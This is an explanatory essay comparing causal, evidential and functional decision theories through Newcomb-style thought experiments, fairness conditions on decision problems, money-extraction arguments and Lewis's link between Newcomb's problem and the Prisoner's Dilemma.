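MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write down what each theory maximises, which makes it easier to see where the verdicts come from. In the formulas below, E is an expected value, U is utility, D is the decision, and "do" means setting something by an outside intervention without changing what came before it:

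CDT: E[U | do(D = d), what you observe]

EDT: E[U | D = d, what you observe]

FDT: E[U | do(decision rule = r)]

The formula for FDT differs in that it evaluates a rule instead of an act and leaves out what you observe. The rule comes before the forecast, so changing the rule changes the forecast too. If the formula held the full box fixed because you can see it, it would not count this effect, so the verdict depends on the moment from which you score. MacDermott and colleagues note that a version of CDT that chose rules without updating on observations would also take one box in transparent Newcomb. It would not need any unusual idea of causation.

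You can leave observations out of the formula and still use them when you act. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, having tasted both, prefers hummus. He argues that if she goes by her earlier expectations, she will absurdly choose avocado. Abram Demski replied that a policy is a function from information to choices, so even by her earlier expectations, "take whichever you turn out to like" beats "take avocado regardless." Judging by earlier expectations gives the same answer as updating except in special cases, such as when a predictor has responded to what you would do with the information.

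### The best disposition and the best act

Philosophers were arguing about this before anyone proposed FDT. David Gauthier held that a choice is rational if it comes from the disposition that is best for the person to have. If someone is better off being a person who keeps agreements, it is rational for them to keep one, even when breaking it would benefit them more at the time. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, because her life depended on being the sort of person who would.

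Parfit objected that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out. Taking the drug was a good decision. But while the drug lasts, the man begs the robber to kill the children he loves, and it would be strange to call this rational just because it comes from a useful condition.

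The example is strong because the man loses his judgement altogether. But the hitchhiker who pays is calm, knows what she is doing and can explain it, so a defender of Gauthier could say that she is following a plan rather than being usefully irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue along these lines. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had, because the predictor responds to your behaviour and a contract is only an expensive way to produce it.

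Parfit's side can answer that binding yourself differs from choosing. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational person who knew of the problem in advance would bind herself to take one box if she could. She would then take one box when the time came, but in his view she would not decide to, because binding turns her later self into something like an automaton carrying out a plan. A rational person can therefore end up taking one box, but not by rationally choosing to.

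MacAskill keeps both judgements by applying CDT separately to everything it could assess, including acts and character. The best of each is the one with the best effects, and he sees no reason why the best character should produce only the best acts. He compares this with chess, where checkmate settles who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. Similarly, you might do best in life by being someone who cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas, even if defecting is the right act in a given one. This explains why the hitchhiker should want to be trustworthy. But once she is in the city, she has to accept the uncomfortable conclusion that paying the driver is a mistake, even though she is lucky to be someone who will pay.

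The earlier you start scoring, the less you know about which dispositions will earn the most money. Schwarz imagines a demon who offers the same two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, so people who would one-box in the ordinary problem leave with $1,000, while two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Someone who knows she will meet Newcomb's predictor has a good reason to become a one-boxer, but if she knows nothing about what is coming, she has no such reason unless she thinks Newcomb's predictor is more common than the demon.

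### How FDT scores the output of a procedure

FDT resembles Gauthier's view, but it doesn't score a disposition or a character. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe its followers as considering which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares spell this out as a calculation. The agent has a model of the world that includes, besides ordinary facts, a variable for what her own decision procedure returns when given her present beliefs and observations. For each option, she:

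- sets that variable to the option;
- changes everything that depends on it, including her own movements and any accurate forecast of them;
- leaves everything else as it was, including lesions and the weather;
- works out the expected utility of the result.

Then she takes the option with the highest figure. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, her figures are the same as EDT's, although she calculates them differently. A causalist does similar surgery on her model but changes only her physical act and its effects.

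In transparent Newcomb, the agent sees a million dollars in the second box and considers what would follow if her procedure returned "take both" on seeing two full boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. She knows the box in front of her is full and uses the imagined situation only to compare outputs, and leaving the $1,000 does better. Yudkowsky and Soares admit to feeling some pull towards taking both, but say that people who give in to it will usually find the box empty.

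This way of scoring can also cover choices made before the agent was born. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the procedure returned "don't", his father would probably have had no children, and the man would not exist. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable. FDT has this result because it scores the output of a procedure that both men run. A theory that scored only the man's own disposition would not have it, because his disposition had no influence on his father.

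The calculation depends on what counts as running or predicting your procedure. MacAskill doubts that most predictors do either. Suppose that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and the predictor decides whether to fill the box by looking at your nationality. She could easily beat chance without modelling anybody's reasoning. On the most natural reading of FDT, her forecasts are merely correlated with your choice, like the lesion, so you should take both boxes. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill thinks that doing so would weaken the case for the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing came from the predictor's success, however she achieved it.

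He adds that there is no clear line between a lesion and a predictor. You could start with a crude physical process that links choices to money and make it gradually more sophisticated until it reasons about you. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

MacAskill raises a further objection, arguing that nothing in two machines themselves settles whether they run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and none where an ordinary one shows it. If the sign means what it means to us, the two calculators are computing different things. But if a missing minus sign marks a negative number in that country, they are computing the same thing, even though the machines are physically unchanged. This worry seems remote when the predictor simulates your brain exactly, but not when the predictor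 takes notes on your character.

FDT can also recommend something other than what you would ideally have committed to. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* notes that the calculation above varies only what the procedure returns for one set of observations. A person who commits in advance can fix a whole plan, including what her copies should do when they see something different. When the copies have different roles in a game, the best plan may not be the one that each would reach separately. The natural response is to use the version of FDT that chooses among policies.

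### Blackmail and the bomb

Schwarz thinks FDT gives bad advice even in ordinary-looking cases. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who pays, though not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so your only options are to pay the dollar or be ruined.

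A LessWrong reader replied that you can't assume you are the real victim. You might be the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer considers before deciding whether to send the letter. If so, refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical. The LessWrong reply would be stronger if the blackmailer predicted your reaction by running a conscious simulation of you, because you might then be the simulation. If she only guesses from your reputation, there is no other conscious person you could be.

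MacAskill's case, Bomb, has much higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right, and left it empty if she expected you to take Left. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

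Under both CDT and EDT, you should pay $100 and live. Under FDT, according to MacAskill, you should take Left, because if your procedure returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks taking Left breaks Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule that he thinks any decision theory should respect. It says that when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most.

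Demski defended the recommendation by scoring the policy from before the prediction. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left even when you see a bomb costs you an average of D divided by a trillion trillion, while a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People regularly accept far greater risks of death to save less than $100, so most of them would choose the Left policy in advance if they thought about it. A causalist would too, if she could commit herself before the predictor ran the simulation.

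Demski also objects to MacAskill's setup. He thinks a decision problem should include a definite account of how people come to face it, and that agents should be scored on how they do across all the situations that account produces. In Bomb, people who would take Left, as FDT recommends, almost never see a bomb, while people who would take Right almost always do. The case looks terrible for FDT because it starts with the agent already facing a bomb.

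Another commenter noticed that the answer depends on what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, she will take it, and the predictor will leave it empty. A real person who then finds a bomb in Left knows the predictor has made a mistake, and an updateless agent can take Right without changing what the simulated person does. Bomb is a problem for FDT only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor predicted what you would do on seeing a bomb.

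With that repair, the defence shows that taking Left is part of an excellent policy, but not that you should take Left once the one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake has happened to you. MacAskill could accept every figure in Demski's argument and still say that the figures concern a choice you no longer have. The loss is much greater than the $100 in counterfactual mugging, but the disagreement is the same.

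### What each standard gives up

Scoring the act from the moment of choice means giving up consistency over time. A follower of CDT can know today that she will do something tomorrow that she would now pay to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that by CDT's own standard she should even stop following it, though only for some problems. Suppose one predictor studies her on Monday and another on Wednesday, and she can rewrite her decision procedure on Tuesday. By CDT's standard, she should make herself take one box from Wednesday's predictor and both boxes from Monday's, although the two problems are otherwise identical. Some causalists, including James Joyce, accept that rational people can be inconsistent in this way. They can say that circumstances change, and that on Tuesday she can still influence Wednesday's forecast but not Monday's.

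Evidentialists face this disadvantage in another form, because they can expect to be worse off for learning something. An evidentialist would pay for a blindfold before looking into the glass boxes, just as the evidentialist in Wells's game paid not to see the light. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since a person who expects information to mislead her can disregard it. An updateless agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she will do the same thing whether or not she looks.

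An updateless agent scores her policy from an earlier moment, so she will sometimes rely on probabilities she no longer believes and choose an option that she knows is worse for her. She also has to decide how early the scoring should start, and the case of Schwarz's demon shows that a different starting point can favour a different policy.

Checking which theory performs better can't settle the matter, because any measure of performance already includes a choice of what to score. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and he proposes to measure a theory by the average utility that would result if everyone in a population had to follow it. This definition is clear, but it scores whole procedures, so a causalist who thinks that acts should be scored has no reason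 to accept it as a neutral test. Schwarz similarly argues that followers of FDT do better if you count the situations that they avoid, such as blackmail, but followers of CDT usually do better if you take each situation as given and look only at what people get from it.

Schwarz thinks that in everyday life we can often avoid both drawbacks by caring about the right things. Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people would pay the driver but take both glass boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure, and they suspect that the wording sways people's intuitions. The driver saved your life and you gave her your word, whereas you owe the predictor nothing. Schwarz thinks such feelings can count when deciding which act is best. If breaking a promise is worse for the hitchhiker than losing $1,000, then paying is her best act in the city, even under CDT, and the driver can foresee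 that she will pay. Pride protects people in the same way if they would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer. This doesn't help with the glass boxes, where no one has made a promise, and Schwarz's causalist would still take both. That doesn't trouble Schwarz, because he thinks such situations almost never arise.

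## Can one decision procedure win every problem?

No decision procedure can do best in every possible problem, because a problem can reward people for the procedure they follow, whatever they do. For example, a mind reader could give a million dollars to anyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else. Followers of EDT and FDT would then get nothing, however they acted. She could favour EDT, or any other theory, in the same way.

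Defenders of FDT accept this but don't think it matters. In the LessWrong post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one of them responds to a critic who imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. The defender replies that a government could torture the followers of any theory, so the example doesn't show which theory is better.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count only what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Problems in which a mind reader pays people for being causalists, or for what they would do in some other problem, are unfair. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why you take one box, as long as you predictably take it. People can choose what they do, even if they can't choose which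 procedure they run.

Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem narrowly fails this test. He added in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if she expects you to decide by tossing a coin. Someone who takes only that box because a coin landed heads therefore does worse than someone who takes only that box after thinking, although both make the same choice.

A causalist might want a stricter standard. A problem is action-determined if its payoffs depend on nothing about you except acts you have already performed. One example is a machine that pays $1,000 when you press a brown button and $10,000 when you press an orange one. A problem is decision-determined if its payoffs can also depend on what you are going to do, or would do, at some decision within the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the predictor fills the box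 before you have done anything.

Records of people's choices and outcomes are not enough to tell whether a problem meets either standard. Suppose everyone who has taken vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. The length of illness could still depend on genes as well as on the choice of vaccine. People with a certain gene might be ill for only a day if they took vaccine B, but we couldn't tell this from the records if none of them had ever taken it.

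### Why the restriction favours some theories

If payoffs depend only on an agent's policy, and the rule that sets them is the same for everybody, an agent who knows the rule can work out the expected payoff of every policy and follow the one with the highest. No other agent can expect a higher payoff. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking one box. The agent needs no view about causes or evidence to do this, and a short computer program could do it too.

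An updateless agent makes essentially this calculation, and so does an agent using the version of FDT that chooses among policies. Defenders of these theories point out that such agents win fair problems, but that is in large part because of how a fair problem is defined.

Causalists can also define fairness to suit themselves in the same way. If only action-determined problems are fair, then the payoff in a fair problem depends on what your act brings about. That is what a causalist maximises, so nobody who faces the same problem can expect to beat her. She can then dismiss Newcomb's problem as unfair. This definition has some appeal, because it holds people to account only for what they have done.

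| Payoffs may depend on | Who wins if she knows the rule | Is Newcomb's problem included? |
|---|---|---|
| acts already performed | a causalist, among others | No |
| the policy | whoever picks the best policy | Yes |
| the theory the agent follows | nobody in every case | Yes |

The argument for scoring policies isn't completely circular. Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, since any act you performed is one you were going to perform. An agent who picks the best policy therefore matches the causalist on the problems the causalist thinks are fair, and beats her on some of the others. The causalist has to explain why the others shouldn't count. She will say that they reward something other than the act, but this will persuade only people who already think the act should earn the score.

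### A fair-looking problem for every theory

Even the stricter standard does not guarantee a winner. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) builds a problem around an arbitrary decision theory, XDT. You may take either of two boxes, but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. You know all of this.

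If XDT permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000 while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits either box, the opaque box is empty, so a person who always takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of XDT, and better than a follower who sometimes takes the opaque box.

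The boxes in this problem hold the same amounts whoever is choosing, so nobody gets better options because of the theory they follow. Whoever sets up the boxes needs to know only what XDT permits, not who follows it. A causalist facing Newcomb's problem can complain that one-boxers get better options than she does, but followers of XDT can't make that complaint here.

The argument that nobody can beat the agent who picks the best policy relies on no policy having a higher expected payoff than hers. It also assumes that she can learn what each option pays before choosing. If XDT is her own procedure, she can't find out what is in the opaque box without first working out what she will do. If she concluded that the box held $2,000, she would take it, and then it would have been empty. So the argument doesn't cover problems like this one.

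Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty. They imagine a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their example of an FDT agent. Fiona always loses, while a causalist might win. They call the game unfair to Fiona and would compare her score with the causalist's score in a game against a copy of himself. But they admit they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another.

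Skalse considers denying that followers of different theories face the same problem. Their surroundings are identical and they see the same things, but if they know which theories they follow, they assign different probabilities to what is in the opaque box. If two people face the same problem only when they have the same beliefs, nobody has done better than a follower of XDT on the same problem. But this defence also applies to Newcomb's problem, where, as Weatherson pointed out in reply to Ahmed, causalists and evidentialists expect different contents in the opaque box. They would not face the same problem either, so the evidentialist could not use her riches to show that she had chosen better.

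Another response is that followers of XDT are right to take the $1,000, because if XDT had recommended the opaque box, they would have got nothing. But the person who gets $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory you already follow. Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two people face different problems.

### Success in a particular world

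In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) tries to base rationality on success without assuming that one theory succeeds everywhere. He compares a decision theorist to an engineer who invents theories and a scientist who tests them, usually by thought experiment. In his view, the results of these tests justify a theory, and any principles behind it come afterwards.

He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to call heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room made the same call. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, so a player who follows it picks at random and wins half the time. A large majority of people say heads and do much better. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it.

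An experiment needs something to vary. If you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, taking both of Newcomb's boxes always earns $1,000 more. If you vary the theory that people follow, theories that recommend one box earn more. Greene prefers to test theories. Once everyone has equally good information, abilities and luck, he finds it odd to think of a person's rationality as a further handicap. He sets three conditions for an ideal test:

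- the agent's probabilities match the real chances;
- she has unlimited ability to calculate;
- the rewards don't refer to the theory she follows.

The last condition is his version of fairness. If someone poisoned all the patients who received a flu treatment, we wouldn't call the treatment ineffective because of that.

On Greene's test, a good theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion case, because no theory Susan could follow would affect whether she has the lesion. Greene finds existing success-first theories inadequate. Under the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory, you keep to plans you have actually made, which doesn't help if you first hear about the predictor after the forecast. Under Christopher Meacham's, you follow the strategy you would have chosen for yourself before you had any evidence. If strategies are judged by their causal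 effects, whether that strategy includes taking one box depends on the chance that the forecast has not yet been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, a chance of about one in a thousand is enough, but Greene doubts that a person with no evidence could assign it a definite probability.

He suspects that no theory does best in all appropriate tests. He thinks a theory is a better guide to the extent that it outperforms others in the cases under study. This standard ranks theories without further assumptions only if one theory does at least as well as its rivals in every case. Otherwise, we have to assume how often each case comes up.

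The need for weights is easy to see with a mind reader whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Like Schwarz's demon, she pays a million dollars to people she expects would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They exclude her because she pays for behaviour in a different problem, but Greene's conditions seem to let her in, since she doesn't ask which theory anyone follows. Suppose that she, like Newcomb's predictor, is right 90% of the time. The average takings are:

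| | From Newcomb's predictor | From the mind reader |
|---|---|---|
| People who would take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| People who would take both boxes | $101,000 | $900,000 |

No policy does well with both Newcomb's predictor and the mind reader. One-boxers end up richer if more than 800/1,599 of these meetings, or about 50.03%, are with the predictor. If the mind reader gave away two million dollars, the threshold would rise to about two-thirds. A success-first theorist could argue that real people are more often judged on their likely conduct than on their answers to a philosophy puzzle, which is probably true. But this depends on who inhabits the world, and a different theory would do better if the inhabitants were different.

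### Selling boxes to a causalist

A weaker win condition than always earning the most is never choosing to lose money when one could walk away and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, argue that CDT fails even this. They grant that any theory can earn less than a rival in a problem that rewards people for following the rival, but such a problem doesn't show anyone choosing a loss. They also think voluntary losses matter more in practice. Few people expect to meet Newcomb's predictor, but anyone who could profit from people who follow CDT would have a reason to seek them out.

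A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, but not both. Yesterday, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them believe that her predictions are 75% accurate. If he buys a box, there is only a 25% chance that it has money in it:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An evidentialist therefore keeps his dollar. A causalist holds the contents of the boxes fixed, because his choice can't affect them. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box then holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. Together these come to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be a half or more. For that box, he expects at least

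0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and he buys. Once he has paid, he treats his own purchase as evidence of what she predicted and values the box at only 75 cents. He could have foreseen that he would regret it.

Since the two theories disagree about how to calculate an expected loss, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and on Monday he expects, as an outsider would, that his purchase will lose 25 cents on average. So he pays the 20 cents, although he would have lost nothing by refusing both offers.

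### How causalists can reply

The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causalist might make that nobody could predict her well enough. If the seller is right with probability ½ + ε, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in each box she expects the buyer to leave. People are predictable enough for this in some settings. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

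Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but CDT doesn't require him to toss one. A causalist never thinks tossing a coin is better than buying the box he currently favours, and if he is indifferent between the boxes, he may choose alphabetically. If the seller can see him toss a coin and responds by emptying both boxes, tossing it would cause him to lose money, so he won't do it.

Some causalists defend the choices themselves. They already accept that it can be rational to pay for a binding promise before Newcomb's forecast and to ignore the promise's purpose afterwards, so they may not be troubled by a buyer whose judgements on Monday and Tuesday conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses her influence over the box in between. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. This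 defence also does not help with the simpler offer, which involves only one decision.

Other causalists change the theory. One proposal allows only ratifiable choices, those that still look best once you know you will make them. The offer has none, because if you expect to buy one box, the other looks better, and if you expect to buy neither, both look full. Another proposal is to follow whatever policy CDT would have recommended at the time of the first decision. This stops the buyer paying 20 cents on Monday, but he still buys a box when there is only one decision. It also has an odd consequence for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had to decide whether to eat a peppermint the day before the predictor studied her, that becomes the first decision, and she should take one box instead of two.

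A more promising change is to let the buyer hold several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks probably empty, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem, the worst case for either option is that the opaque box is empty, and taking both boxes still earns $1,000 more. A causalist who accepts this change still two-boxes and keeps her dollar, but she no longer judges options by ordinary expected value.

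In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells also defend two-boxing but reject the usual argument for it. They give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle, on which that argument depends, and replace the principle with one that links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. The box-selling offer is therefore strong evidence against orthodox CDT, but not against taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

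### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, from his 2014 book, turns Newcomb's problem into a sequence of decisions. A simple example with made-up stakes shows how a second decision can cause trouble for a causalist. After choosing her boxes but before opening them, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw her choice. She can bet that the predictor was right, which wins $1,000 or loses $3,000, or that the predictor was wrong, which wins $3,000 or loses $1,000.

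A causalist who expects to take both boxes will take them, even if she allows for the bet to come. She then thinks that the predictor was probably right, and betting on this is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $3,000, or $600. Her total appears below beside what she would have had by doing the opposite at both steps:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take both, bet that the predictor was right | $998,000 | $2,000 |
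| Take one, bet that the predictor was wrong | $999,000 | $3,000 |

The second plan pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor expected, which is the causalist's own reason for taking both boxes in the ordinary problem. She can reply that the second plan was never really available to her, because if she had taken one box, she would have expected the predictor to be right about that too and would have bet accordingly.

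Neal defends CDT by asking how a predictor could really work. He argues that Newcomb insurance would require fantastic technology, unlike the ordinary problem, which needs only a statistical predictor. He accepts that CDT can become unstable if the predictor simulates people's thoughts, meaning that the best choice changes as you change your mind about what you will do. But he argues that reasonable ways of resolving this lead to a sensible decision.

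This reply fits Neal's general view that we can trust our intuitions only about cases we can picture concretely. It won't satisfy someone who thinks a theory should give consistent advice even in impossible cases. It would also work less well against the box-selling offer, where a seller with any edge over chance can make money, provided the buyer can't work out which box she expects him to take.

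### A letter to an evidentialist

Evidentialists can lose money to a predictor too. Yudkowsky and Soares give a case called XOR blackmail, taken from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. You hear a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to your house. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what you would do if she wrote to ask for $1,000. She sends the letter only if you have termites or would pay, but not both. She explains all this in the letter, and she is never wrong.

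You receive the letter. If you pay, you can be certain the house is sound, and if you refuse, you can be certain it has termites. An evidentialist would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But whether the house has termites was settled before the predictor wrote the letter, and paying doesn't change it. Suppose one house in ten has termites. People who would refuse lose $100,000 on average. People who would pay have termites just as often, and also pay $1,000 whenever their house is sound, so they lose $100,900 on average.

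The tickle defence, which let some evidentialists keep smoking, doesn't help here. An evidentialist pays even if she knows exactly how she reasons and fully expects to pay. She can point out that among people who receive the letter, payers do better than refusers, but that is only because the predictor writes to payers when their houses are sound and to refusers when they aren't. Before any letter came, she would have spent up to $900 to make sure she would refuse.

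Causalists refuse to pay because paying has no effect on the termites. Followers of FDT refuse because changing the output of their procedure would change the circumstances in which the letter arrives, but not whether they have termites. Followers of FDT also decline the seller's boxes, so they pass both tests. Critics would say that FDT has a worse problem than losing a dollar, because it requires choosing certain death in the Bomb case.

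Passing such tests is not much of an achievement in itself. A person who never pays anybody will lose no money to the seller or the letter writer, but she will also refuse to pay the driver in the desert. If the driver can tell that she won't pay, she will die there.

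## Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Lewis argued in 1979 that each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma faces Newcomb's problem, with the other player in the predictor's place. He was replying to people who refuse to draw any lesson from Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever meet its predictor. He thought they probably face the same problem in daily life, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". The political scientist Steven Brams had already described the dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem in his 1975 paper *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*. Lewis went further by claiming that, as puzzles about rationality, the two are the same problem. If he is right, anyone who takes one box should also cooperate with a partner who is enough like her, and anyone who takes both boxes should defect.

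### Lewis's argument

Lewis starts by changing the prizes. Two prisoners sit apart, and each may take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it there. Taking the money counts as ratting. If a prisoner leaves it, his partner receives $1,000,000. If neither rats, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both rat, they get $1,000 each. If only one rats, he gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each prisoner's four possible payoffs are the same as those in Newcomb's problem.

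If you are one of the prisoners, three things are true of your situation:

1. You may take or leave $1,000.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
3. You get the million if and only if your partner leaves his $1,000.

The first two are also true in Newcomb's problem. The third becomes "you get the million if and only if the predictor forecasts that you will leave the $1,000". Lewis turns this condition into the prisoner's condition by removing details that he thinks don't matter:

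- The forecast need not come before your choice, as long as your choice can't affect it.
- Nobody needs to make a forecast at all. The million could depend on some process whose result would justify a forecast, even if no one ever draws the conclusion.
- Simulation is a process of this kind. Someone could put a replica of you in a replica of your situation and see whether it takes its $1,000.
- The replica can be a poor one, since EDT and CDT disagree even if it matches you only slightly more often than chance.
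- The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, such as your fellow prisoner.

Your partner's choice can therefore replace the forecast. Your choice plays the same role for him, so the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

Lewis would rat, however alike the prisoners were and however certain they were of choosing alike, because ratting dominates. An evidentialist who cooperates with a like-minded partner does so because she wants the million for herself, not out of generosity. She regards leaving the $1,000 as a sign that she will get the million.

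### How alike the players must be

Let q be the probability that your partner makes the same choice as you, and assume that it is the same whichever choice you make. With Lewis's prizes, EDT favours cooperating once q is above 0.5005, as in Newcomb's problem. With the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected values are:

Cooperate: q × 3 + (1 − q) × 0 = 3q

Defect: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q

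These are equal when q is 5/7, or about 71%. So if your partner matches you 60% of the time, according to EDT you should cooperate in Lewis's version and defect in the usual one.

The threshold moves because the two kinds of outcome carry different stakes. If you and your partner match, cooperating beats defecting by R − P. If you don't match, defecting beats cooperating by T − S. EDT favours cooperating when

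q > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

With Lewis's prizes, the two stakes are almost equal, so a partner slightly better than chance is enough. *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (Badici, 2023) gives an example with a much higher threshold, in which the visible box holds $1,000 and the opaque one holds at most $1,100.

| | Gain from cooperating if you match | Gain from defecting if you don't | Threshold for q |
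|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's prizes | $999,000 | $1,001,000 | 50.05% |
| Customary payoffs | 2 points | 5 points | 71.4% |
| Badici's prizes | $100 | $2,100 | 95.5% |

A further difference appears when q is not the same for both choices. Let a be the probability that your partner cooperates if you do, and c the probability that he cooperates if you defect. With Lewis's prizes, EDT favours cooperating whenever a exceeds c by more than 0.001. With the customary payoffs, it does so only when 3a exceeds 1 + 4c. If c is 0.2, a must be above 0.6. If c is above 0.5, EDT favours defecting even if he is certain to cooperate when you do. The difference arises because ratting in Lewis's story always adds $1,000, while defecting in the customary game adds 2 points if your partner cooperates but only 1 if he defects, so an evidentialist gains more by defecting when she expects him to cooperate anyway.

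Lewis knew that with some payoffs, or with partners too unlike each other, the theories would agree on ratting. He thought such a case could still count as a version of Newcomb's problem because the three conditions hold. Badici accepts this, but notes that anyone who defines Newcomb's problem by the conflict between the two ways of reasoning will say that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas qualify.

### Playing against an exact copy

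If your partner is an exact copy of you with the same evidence, q is 1. Cooperating then earns 3 points and defecting earns 1, so followers of EDT and FDT cooperate. Two causalist copies defect and get 1 point each.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) thought that players could reach the cooperative result without being copies, as long as they were all rational. In *Metamagical Themas*, he compares them to two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 and both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, it should give every good reasoner the same answer. Then they all cooperate or all defect, and each prefers that they all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and take into account that the others do too. A superrational player cooperates even when the others' answers are already in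 sealed envelopes, although changing her mind would change only her beliefs about what the envelopes contain.

Superrational players can reason in the same way and still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's games, a tycoon invites twenty people to send him a telegram and will pay a billion dollars if exactly one of them does. If they all reply or all stay silent, nobody gets anything. Each should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it lands on one particular number, which gives each of them a chance of just under 2% of winning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, randomising doesn't help. If both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² points, which is highest when p is 1.

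A causalist can agree that good reasoning gives everyone the same answer, but she thinks the answer is to defect. Hofstadter chooses between a world in which reason tells everyone to cooperate and one in which it tells everyone to defect. If reason has a fixed answer, only one of these worlds is possible, just as 507 divided by 13 is 39 even if someone would prefer 49. Defenders of FDT have the same difficulty when they try to explain what would follow if a fixed function returned a different output.

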